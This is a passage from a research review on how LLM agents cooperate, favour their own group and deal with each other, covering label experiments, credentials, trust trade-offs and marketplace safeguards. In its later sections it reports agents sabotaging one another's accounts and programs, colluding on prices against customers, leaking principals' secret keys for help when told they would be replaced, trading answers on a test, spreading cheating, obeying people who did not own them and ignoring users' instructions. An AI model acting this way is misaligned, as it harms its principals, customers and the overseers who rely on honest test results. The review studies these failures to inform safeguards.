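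| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

In the costly version, history increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and in 11 of them the increase was about 3.5 to 8 points. History usually added little in the free version, where models often gave insiders nearly all the points based on the label alone. Favouritism grew with the number of rounds, although GPT-5.6 Terra reached its maximum after two.

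Agents also judged newcomers by their group's record. Chen added a line to the log announcing two newcomers, one from each group, who had not yet dealt with anyone. On 13 of the 15 models, agents that had seen ten rounds of play favoured the newcomer with their own label more than agents without that history did. For GPT-4.1 mini, the difference was 3.5 points.

The same history made agents more generous overall. They kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without it, depending on the model, and 2.8 or less with it for all but two of the models. A history of favouritism may therefore leave an outsider with a smaller share of the points given away, but of a larger total.

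### Copying the group or repaying its members

Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones to test whether agents favour their own group regardless of how the groups have behaved. When everyone in the script divided points equally, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points on all the OpenAI models. When the agent's own group favoured the other group, every model did too.

These scripts also explain why GPT-6 Astra had seemed immune to favouritism. In live play, it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Every agent in its societies had started with an even split, so none saw any favouritism to copy. After a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, GPT-6 Astra favoured members of its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

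Astra's even-handedness may therefore depend on which other agents it interacts with. In each of Chen's societies, all the agents ran on the same model. In a mixed population, a few agents that favour their own group might lead others to do the same.

Chen calls the mechanism conformity, meaning that agents copy what they have seen their group do. The evidence against a fixed preference for their own group is strong, but the evidence for conformity over reciprocity is weaker. The logs included what others had given the agent as well as each other. If insiders favoured the other group, they presumably gave the agent less too, so an agent that favoured outsiders may have been reciprocating rather than conforming. Individual records certainly mattered. When a particular insider had been stingy to the agent and a particular outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider,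 even though each group as a whole favoured itself. The four smallest still favoured the insider.

Chen also tested a script in which two insiders mistreated the agent for five rounds while the rest of the group went along with it. On most models, the agent then kept 8 or 9 of its ten points, even when it could give them to insiders who had not been involved. A public reprimand by the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or the return of the points. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured insiders by 9.3 points if there had been a reprimand, 6.9 if the offenders had returned the points, 6.1 if they had apologised and 2.3 if nobody had done anything. Agents that learn from their group's conduct would be expected to respond this way, because a reprimand shows that the group does not accept what the two did.

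The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Each result comes from four to eight societies. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the history effect for GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect held under every wording for the nine stronger models.

### Factions among agents with a common goal

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave agents a common goal, which Chen's agents lacked, and found that visible labels still divided them. Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of open-weight models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message about it to two agents of its choice.

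In one game, the agents had 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted agents out one at a time, by a two-thirds majority, until the number left was no larger than the smallest family's starting size. The agents succeeded or failed as a group, and none gained by being elected or avoiding removal.

To look for factions, the researchers built an agreement graph for each run. An arrow from agent A to agent B is weighted by how often B's next vote matched the vote A had just sent it. If A contacted B four times and B's next vote matched three times, the weight is 0.75. Dividing by the number of contacts prevents two agents from looking close merely because they talk a lot.

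The researchers then applied two tests. The first compared the average weight between agents with the same label to the average between agents with different labels. The second used an algorithm to search for clusters of agents that often agreed, this time using the number of matches. It then scored how well these clusters fitted the labels, from about 0 for a fit no better than chance to 1 for a perfect fit. The researchers called a set-up factional only if it passed both tests over 50 runs.

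The table gives the second score for groups of twelve, made up of four families with three agents each.

| What agents saw | What the clusters were compared with | Election | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| True family names | True families | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.04 | 0.03 |
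| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.21 | 0.75 |

All 24 set-ups with visible family names were factional, and none of the 12 without labels were. Shuffling the names shows that agents were not simply agreeing with models that wrote or reasoned like themselves. They also could not reliably detect the false names. When asked which family they belonged to, models given a false family name repeated it in 78 per cent of answers and gave the true one in 11 per cent. The colour labels rule out the reputation of a family name as the cause, since agents had no reason to think better of teal than of maroon.

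These factions were expensive. The next table compares groups that saw no labels with groups that saw true family names.

| | Success without labels (%) | Success with labels (%) | Tokens without labels (thousands) | Tokens with labels (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 9 agents | 100 | 96 | 91 | 161 |
| Election, 12 agents | 99 | 86 | 114 | 208 |
| Election, 25 agents | 99 | 84 | 216 | 403 |
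| Removal, 9 agents | 100 | 89 | 166 | 227 |
| Removal, 12 agents | 82.5 | 50 | 219 | 295 |
| Removal, 25 agents | 8 | 0 | 623 | 711 |

On average, labels lowered the success rate from 96 to 81 per cent and made groups take 30 per cent more rounds and generate 55 per cent more tokens. The success rates appear to leave out the 25-agent removal game, which hardly any group finished. Including it would lower them to 81 per cent without labels and 67 per cent with labels.

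Agents could behave this way without liking insiders, because the candidates in the election were otherwise interchangeable and a label gave each agent an easy way to choose. But in a group of twelve, a candidate needs nine votes and a family has only three, so nobody can win if agents all back their own families. Any rule that led every agent to the same candidate would have worked. In the removal game, the target equalled the size of the smallest family, which may have suggested to agents that one family could survive intact. This could partly explain why the factions there were stronger.

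The agents still split when questions had an objectively correct answer. In another version, they discussed difficult science questions and elected one agent to answer for the group. Labels lowered the share of correct group answers from 82 to 75 per cent with nine agents and from 72 to 64 per cent with twelve. The researchers did not test closed models, so it is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra, for example, would form factions in these games.

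### Small preferences over many turns

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, followed societies of twenty agents for 500 turns. The agents ran on six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Half of each society was labelled Kappa and half Tilon. At each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose to compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Each agent had a trust score for every other agent, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral response didn't change their trust.

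When partners' labels were hidden, agents trusted insiders and outsiders almost equally. When labels were visible, agents on all six models treated insiders better. Llama agents, for example, complimented insiders 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders and gave outsiders more neutral responses instead. By the end, average trust in insiders exceeded trust in outsiders by 0.014 to 0.100, depending on the model, and the gap was still growing.

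The size of that gap depends as much on the simulation as on the models. Lee calculated that each percentage point of difference in who received compliments would add about 0.012 to the gap over 500 turns, largely because the rules reward both sides of a friendly exchange. If the marketplace updated trust more slowly, the same preference would produce a smaller gap. The difference in how agents treated their partners is better evidence of the models' own behavior.

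An auditor who only counted hostile acts would miss that difference, because agents did not criticise or gossip more when labels were visible. The auditor would have to compare how agents treated each group.

In a third condition, Lee limited each agent to two acts of cooperation or offers of alliance in every ten of its own turns, expecting that scarcity might increase favouritism. The trust gap was instead somewhat smaller on all six models. This resembles Chen's finding that favouritism shrinks when agents must give something up to show it, but compliments remained unlimited, and the limit itself reduced the number of acts that build trust.

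*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such preferences spread, using a mathematical model of 100 agents that exchange opinions. An agent's trust in a speaker rises when they agree and falls when they disagree. A biased agent overestimates its agreement with insiders and underestimates its agreement with outsiders. For example, if an agent with a bias of 1 agrees with a message by 0.5, the message counts as agreement of 1.5 when it comes from an insider and as disagreement of 0.5 when it comes from an outsider. The same message therefore raises the agent's trust in the insider but lowers its trust in the outsider.

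The result depended on the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it. In some simulations, the population split into two hostile camps unrelated to the labels, so a split alone is not evidence of bias. In others, the camps followed the labels, and when the bias was very strong, agents trusted others with the same label regardless of their opinions. Testing a single agent would not reveal which outcome to expect. When the researchers tested the rule for updating trust on a language model, the model's trust changed in the predicted direction in 86 per cent of 712 cases.

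### Rivalry between teams

Agents can also cooperate more when they are assigned group labels. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six agents played a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three sets of rules. In the first, every agent played every other and tried to maximise its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the highest team score, and agents played only members of the other team. In the third, agents played both teammates and rivals and tried to maximise both their own score and their team's. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, averaged over five tournaments.

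| | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21 | 13 | 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 | 59 | 55 |

Combining repeated play with rivalry raised cooperation for Qwen3 and Phi-4, mainly in matches between teammates. Cogito cooperated most under rivalry alone, but it did worst when asked about the rules and its opponents' behaviour, so its moves may not have been deliberate.

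The goal in the prompt changed along with the teams, so the experiment does not show that team names made the agents cooperate. Under the prompt's payoffs, two teammates earn 6 points for their team if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so an agent that follows its instruction to raise the team's score should cooperate with a teammate even if the labels have no effect on it. The second column also contains no matches between teammates, so part of the rise from the second column to the third reflects a change of partners.

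Agents cooperated more under the combined rules than under repeated play alone even in the first round of each match, when they did not know who their opponent was or which team it belonged to. First-round cooperation was 39 per cent compared with 27 per cent for Qwen3, and 43 per cent compared with 29 per cent for Phi-4. Two of each agent's five opponents under the combined rules were teammates, which gave it some reason to start by cooperating.

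### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in how much an agent loses by following a label. Labels had a large effect when Chen's agents gave away points they could not keep, and when Lee's agents could compliment insiders without giving anything up. In the voting games, an individual agent lost nothing at first by preferring an insider, although this later hurt the group. When agents had to give up their own points, a bare label mattered much less and history mattered more. A real model name may still matter when resources are at stake, as in the welfare tests described earlier, where Claude favoured partners labelled as Claude models.

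The task also matters, since an agent can always divide points evenly but has to choose one candidate when electing a leader. Astra's even split has no equivalent in the election, so the two results don't contradict each other.

More capable models are not consistently fairer. In Chen's free version, GPT-4.1 nano favoured insiders by 1.6 points, the much stronger GPT-5.6 Terra favoured them by 9.6, and GPT-6 Astra did not favour them at all. Lee and Del Giudice's team used fairly small open models, so their results may not hold for the newest ones.

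Step-by-step reasoning also seems to weaken the effect of group labels. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions to which seven peers had all given the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 16.4 per cent when the peers shared the model's arbitrary colour label and fell to 4.2 per cent when they had the other colour. When the models reasoned step by step, the three figures were 6.7, 8.0 and 4.8 per cent.

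Some models may recognise the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B refused to divide resources between minimal groups in 23.8 per cent of cases in one version of the task, but in only about 2 per cent when it was given a personality. Its favouritism in the remaining answers was modest. An average that leaves out refusals may therefore describe only the cases in which the model was willing to favour one group. However, recognition cannot easily explain the results from Chen's scripted histories, because a model repeating what it had read about minimal groups would not favour outsiders.

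### One label for everyone

If labels divide agents, giving them all the same label might unite them, but none of these experiments compares a common label with no label. Chen's tests show that agents adapt quickly to a new label. Agents that changed groups favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with their old one on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, by 9.8 points for GPT-5.6 Terra. Merging two groups under one name could therefore improve how strangers from those groups treat each other.

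But a common label could make matters worse for anyone left out. Suppose a marketplace has four agents from each of two companies and two independent agents. With company labels, the second company's agents and the independent agents are all outsiders to an agent from the first company, so the labels give it no reason to prefer either group. If the two companies adopt a common label, each of their eight agents will have seven insiders among its nine possible partners instead of three, and will tend to choose the other company's agents over the independent ones.

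A label shared by every AI agent in a system may still exclude people. In a study by Soffer and colleagues, telling models that some participants were AI assistants like them and others were human made the models more likely to follow other AI assistants' mistakes, without clearly making them less likely to follow people's. The models followed a wrong majority of AI assistants 17.4 per cent of the time, up from 13.3 per cent without labels. They followed a wrong human majority 11.8 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels.

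The wording of a label may also matter, since Perrault and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Sol treated an identical copy better when the copy was described as its "continuation" than as its "fork". Chen's scripted histories suggest that a new label would reduce favouritism less than a record of fair dealing would. Agents that had watched everyone divide points equally hardly favoured their own group, even though they still belonged to separate groups.

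## Cooperation among deployed agents

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents chose between a few known moves with known payoffs. A deployed agent has email, files, payment accounts and software tools, and nobody labels any of its actions "cooperate". It also acts for a principal, who bears the loss if a partner cheats, and it may hold that principal's secrets.

Agents from different companies are only beginning to deal with each other. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to each other. Agents more often met by accident, in a shared document, calendar or codebase. Inside one company, a principal can inspect and change every agent involved. In a marketplace with common rules, each company controls only its own agents, and on the open internet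 there may be no common rules.

### What credentials establish

A credential is a signed statement that others can check. For example, a company can sign a statement that a particular agent may buy hardware for up to $20,000 until Friday. The agent attaches the statement to its offers and signs each offer with its own cryptographic key. A selling agent can then confirm that the offer came from that agent, that nobody has altered it, and that the company authorised a purchase of that size. If the company lowers the limit, it can revoke the statement. A selling agent that checked for revocations before closing a deal would have caught the outdated spending limit in Reid and colleagues' marketplace example.

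*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes several protocols that standardise such checks. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, covers agents' identities, spending limits and revocation. The Agent Commerce Protocol covers a whole deal between two agents. They sign the terms, place the payment and the goods in escrow with a third party, and wait for an evaluator agent to judge whether the goods meet the terms. The escrow then releases or returns the money. In early 2026 most of these protocols were drafts or had few users. The most mature, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, mainly lets agents pay for online services.

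Agents without such checks are easy to mislead. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. Some agents obeyed people who did not own them, and some were vulnerable to impersonation.

| What a partner wants to know | What can establish it |
|---|---|
| Who sent this message? | A signature and a registered identity |
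| May the sender agree to this deal? | A signed statement of its authority |
| Does that authority still hold? | A check for revocation |
| Is the money there? | Escrow |
| Did the goods meet the terms? | An evaluator's judgement |
| Will the sender cooperate when it could gain by cheating? | None of the above |

A credential that a cheat can also get is no evidence that the sender will cooperate. Such a credential still helps indirectly, because a record or a contract is of little use unless it is clear whom it applies to. A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent's principal wanted the deal. Mao and colleagues warn that text planted by an attacker can trigger an unauthorised trade, and the agent's signature on that trade would be genuine.

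Two honest agents can also sign the same message and mean different things by it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buying agent means 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July.

### Too trusting and too suspicious

An agent often has to decide whether to believe a partner whose identity it knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments on this decision with Claude models.

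In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, but one of them lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

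In the other experiment, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups of other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

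Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more suspicious or more trusting would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. A suspicious agent is better protected from a lying scout, but it is also more likely to ignore the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. Suppose a cautious agent accepts half of all correct dissents and a tenth of all lies, while an open agent accepts 90 per cent of correct dissents and half of all lies. If 60 per cent of dissenters are correct, the open agent judges 74 per cent of cases correctly and the cautious one 66 per cent. If only 40 per cent are correct, the two figures are reversed. The best level of trust therefore depends on how common liars are, which an agent among strangers does not know.

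Anthropic inferred this trade-off from two separate tasks and did not vary how suspicious a given model was. Robinson and colleagues came closer to measuring it with their vigilance harness, which made bad advice much less harmful but also removed most of the benefit of good advice. But the trade-off is not fixed, because Mythos 5 did best on both of Anthropic's tasks. An agent can do better by judging each source separately. One of Anthropic's benchmarks in the scout experiment was a simple rule that ignored any scout once two others had contradicted it. Such a rule works only if the agent can recognise the same scout the next time.

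### Working on the same system

Agents cooperate most easily when they share a goal and hardly depend on each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents a common forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Mythos Preview agents sharing the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because about half of its finds were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the same code, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. They had only 12 finds in common, so using both would uncover more flaws than using either alone.

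When agents had to build a computer game together, newer models such as Opus 4.8 avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared a lot of code and still got most of its changes accepted.

Conflicting instructions caused much more trouble in another experiment, in which Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. With every model tested, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. No agent had a hostile principal, but they had all mistaken a conflict between their instructions for hostility.

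Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out, or did not end. The truce rate does not reflect all of the aggression, since Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

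These agents were copies, but their similarity did not help them at first because each reasoned its way to the same suspicion. Similarly, when Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Similar agents can also exhaust a shared resource. When agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity, they all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

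### Help in return for a secret

When agents reciprocate, one may return a favour by giving away something that belongs to its principal. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a study in which agents built on cheap coding models gave up secret keys, which work like passwords, when other agents offered to help them finish stalled tasks.

Even a small chance of a leak matters when an agent deals with many partners. If each offer of help had an independent 10 per cent chance of extracting a secret, ten offers would have a 65 per cent chance of extracting at least one. Tests that ask a model a single question may miss this. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month of social life among thousands of agents and found that models violated privacy more in extended social exchanges than in single-turn tests.

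The agent's own instructions can add to the pressure. According to Udinmwen, coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told that they would be replaced if they failed. An agent told this may count the help it gets as progress but not count the exposed password as a loss, as its principal would.

### Whose interests cooperation serves

Agents that cooperate well can also cooperate against their customers. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which each agent bought for 10. In the standard theory of such markets, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so in a single round the sellers undercut each other until the price is close to 10.

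Repetition changes this, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *n* sellers keep the price high and split a total profit of 1 equally each round, and any undercutting starts a permanent price war. Let *d* again be the chance of another round. A seller who keeps the price high earns 1/*n* per round, or 1/(*n*(1 − *d*)) in total on average. A seller who undercuts earns almost 1 once and nothing afterwards. Sellers therefore do at least as well by colluding if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight.

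Anthropic's agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Banning messages between sellers may therefore do very little to prevent collusion in a marketplace. The operator would also have to watch for prices that move together, a pattern that individual customers are not well placed to see.

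In that experiment the sellers' principals gained at the customers' expense, but in other cases cooperation worked against the principals themselves. Some of the Mythos 5 agents with conflicting instructions settled their dispute with a contest over which language ran fastest. One agent, told to use Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. That was better than sabotage, but the users might have had good reasons for their choice that a speed contest would not reveal.

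Cooperation between agents can also make a test's results unreliable. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used a public wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Each agent that received an answer benefited, but its results no longer reflected what it could do alone.

Agents sometimes resist misconduct by other agents. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat and the cheating spread. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence so far that any agent in the Hugging Face incident tried to report or stop the group. The agents used a message board to share ways of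 breaking in, which made the group more capable than its individual members. A way to report misconduct to a person might have been useful in the first case, but the agents in the second probably would not have used it.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports on cases, documented by the research organisation METR, in which agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group. A principal who owns the whole group may welcome this. If the agents have different principals, an agent that makes this sacrifice puts other principals' interests ahead of its own principal's.

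### Permissions, deposits and screening

The simplest protection is to limit what an agent can do or reveal. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the permissions its role needs and letting no single agent both start and approve an important action, as companies already do with employees. An agent that never sees a password cannot trade it for help. In the dispute over the server program, one Mythos Preview agent noted that its administrator rights would let it cut off the others' access. Without those rights, it would have had to negotiate or ask for help.

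These limits work whatever the partner intends, so the principal does not have to estimate how likely the partner is to cooperate. They work best when the payment system or server enforces them, because a partner may be able to persuade an agent to ignore a limit written in its prompt. However, the limits also block useful actions that the principal did not foresee. Reid and colleagues add that agents can acquire new tools and channels while they are running, so a list of permissions drawn up at the start may not stay complete.

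A company can widen an agent's permissions in stages as evidence of safe behavior accumulates. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing that gradually increases exposure to possible harm. Staged access has the same weakness as starting with small deals, because an agent can behave well until it has enough access to make cheating worthwhile. Agents that will work together should be tested together, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. An agent should also return to an earlier stage when its model or prompt changes.

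Deposits deter defection only if someone can detect it. Suppose each agent in the running dilemma puts down a deposit *D* and loses it if an evaluator concludes that the agent defected. The evaluator catches a real defection with probability *r* and wrongly blames a cooperator with probability *m*. An agent gains 1 by defecting but raises its expected loss by (*r* − *m*)*D*, so cooperating is better if *D* is above 1/(*r* − *m*). With *r* at 0.9 and *m* at 0.1, any deposit above 1.25 is enough. With a deposit of about 1.25, a cooperator loses about 0.13 on average.

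The arrangement fails if the evaluator is poor. If *r* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.2, the deposit must exceed 10, and two honest agents would each lose at least 2 on average through mistakes. That loss cancels their gain from cooperating, so they would do better not to take part. Mao and colleagues warn that evaluator agents are also a target for attack. Contracts and mediators did well in laboratory games where the rules detected every defection, but a deposit on "good work" depends on a judgement that someone may be able to manipulate.

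Principals can also screen models before using them. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six short games. They then formed teams of agents from each model and gave each team a shared budget to analyse data and write a scientific report.

One of the games closely resembles such teamwork. Ten agents in two groups can each draw up to 10 units from a common pool to improve their own work. A group's output depends on the quality of each member's work, multiplied together, so one careless member can ruin it. Everyone is rewarded only if both groups produce enough. If all the agents draw the same whole number of units, they need at least 6 each to succeed. Drawing 10 each also succeeds but wastes resources.

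The table shows how much the reports' scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, differed for models whose behaviour in a game measured one standard deviation higher. The figures control for model size and results on three standard tests.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing more from the pool in the game above | −2 | −16 | −23 |
| More effort when the lowest effort sets the reward | +2 | −4 | −10 |
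| Taking more from a common resource | −7 | +65 | +4 (unclear) |
| Taking more when others can punish it | +2 | −52 | +31 |
| Giving more to one's own group | −5 | +15 | −27 |
| Giving more to avert a collective loss | 0 | +1 | −2 |

The only consistent warning sign came from the first game, where models that drew heavily on a shared pool tended to produce worse reports. In the other games, more cooperative models scored better on some measures and worse on others. The figures of +65 and −52 are probably not real effects of that size. They come from two versions of almost the same game, and if models behave similarly in both, the analysis cannot reliably separate their effects. It also estimates the influence of eleven characteristics from only 41 models. Kumar and colleagues report associations and do not claim that behaviour in the games causes the differences in scores.

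Screening with twenty rounds of all six games takes about half an hour, roughly as long as three runs of the scientific task. A company could use the games to decide which models to test further, but not which partners to trust, because the teams in the experiment shared a goal and a model. A rival's agent shares neither and may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Who should see an agent's identity

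In Del Giudice and colleagues' voting games, letting agents see each other's family names divided the groups and made them fail more often. One response is to show each agent's identity only to the orchestrator, the program or organisation that assigns work and enforces the rules. The orchestrator could still trace mistakes and withdraw permissions, but the other agents would have no label on which to base favouritism.

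Hiding identity entirely would remove much of what makes cooperation possible. Agents must be able to recognise each other later to learn which ones lie, reward reliable partners or expect favours to be returned. A neutral, lasting pseudonym would keep them recognisable. Other agents might see that "agent 17" had delivered 40 of its last 41 orders, but not which company or model was behind it. The orchestrator would have to tie the pseudonym to the principal so that a cheat couldn't escape its record by taking a new name.

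Pseudonyms let a company hide that it runs several agents. If an agent stops believing any scout that two others contradict, a company that secretly controls two scouts can discredit an honest one. The orchestrator could prevent this by revealing which agents share an owner without naming the owner. Agents might then form factions based on shared ownership, though probably less readily than around a family name. The voting games did not test this, because they compared visible labels with no labels.

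Anyone harmed by an agent needs to know who is responsible for it, not just its pseudonym. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions. No such party was identified for the agents on the public wiki, so people have had to rely on indirect clues. Axios reports that an independent researcher looked for more of them by searching for their odd names and repeated phrases, and that volunteers have traced likely activity to at least 14 websites.

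A marketplace could require the orchestrator to disclose an agent's principal to anyone with a well-founded complaint. But if the orchestrator belongs to one of the competing companies, it might protect its own agents, as the dishonest host did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulation. Someone independent would therefore need to hold a copy of the identity register. The open internet usually has no orchestrator to keep a register, so an agent may have to ask a stranger for its identity directly and accept the risk of favouritism.
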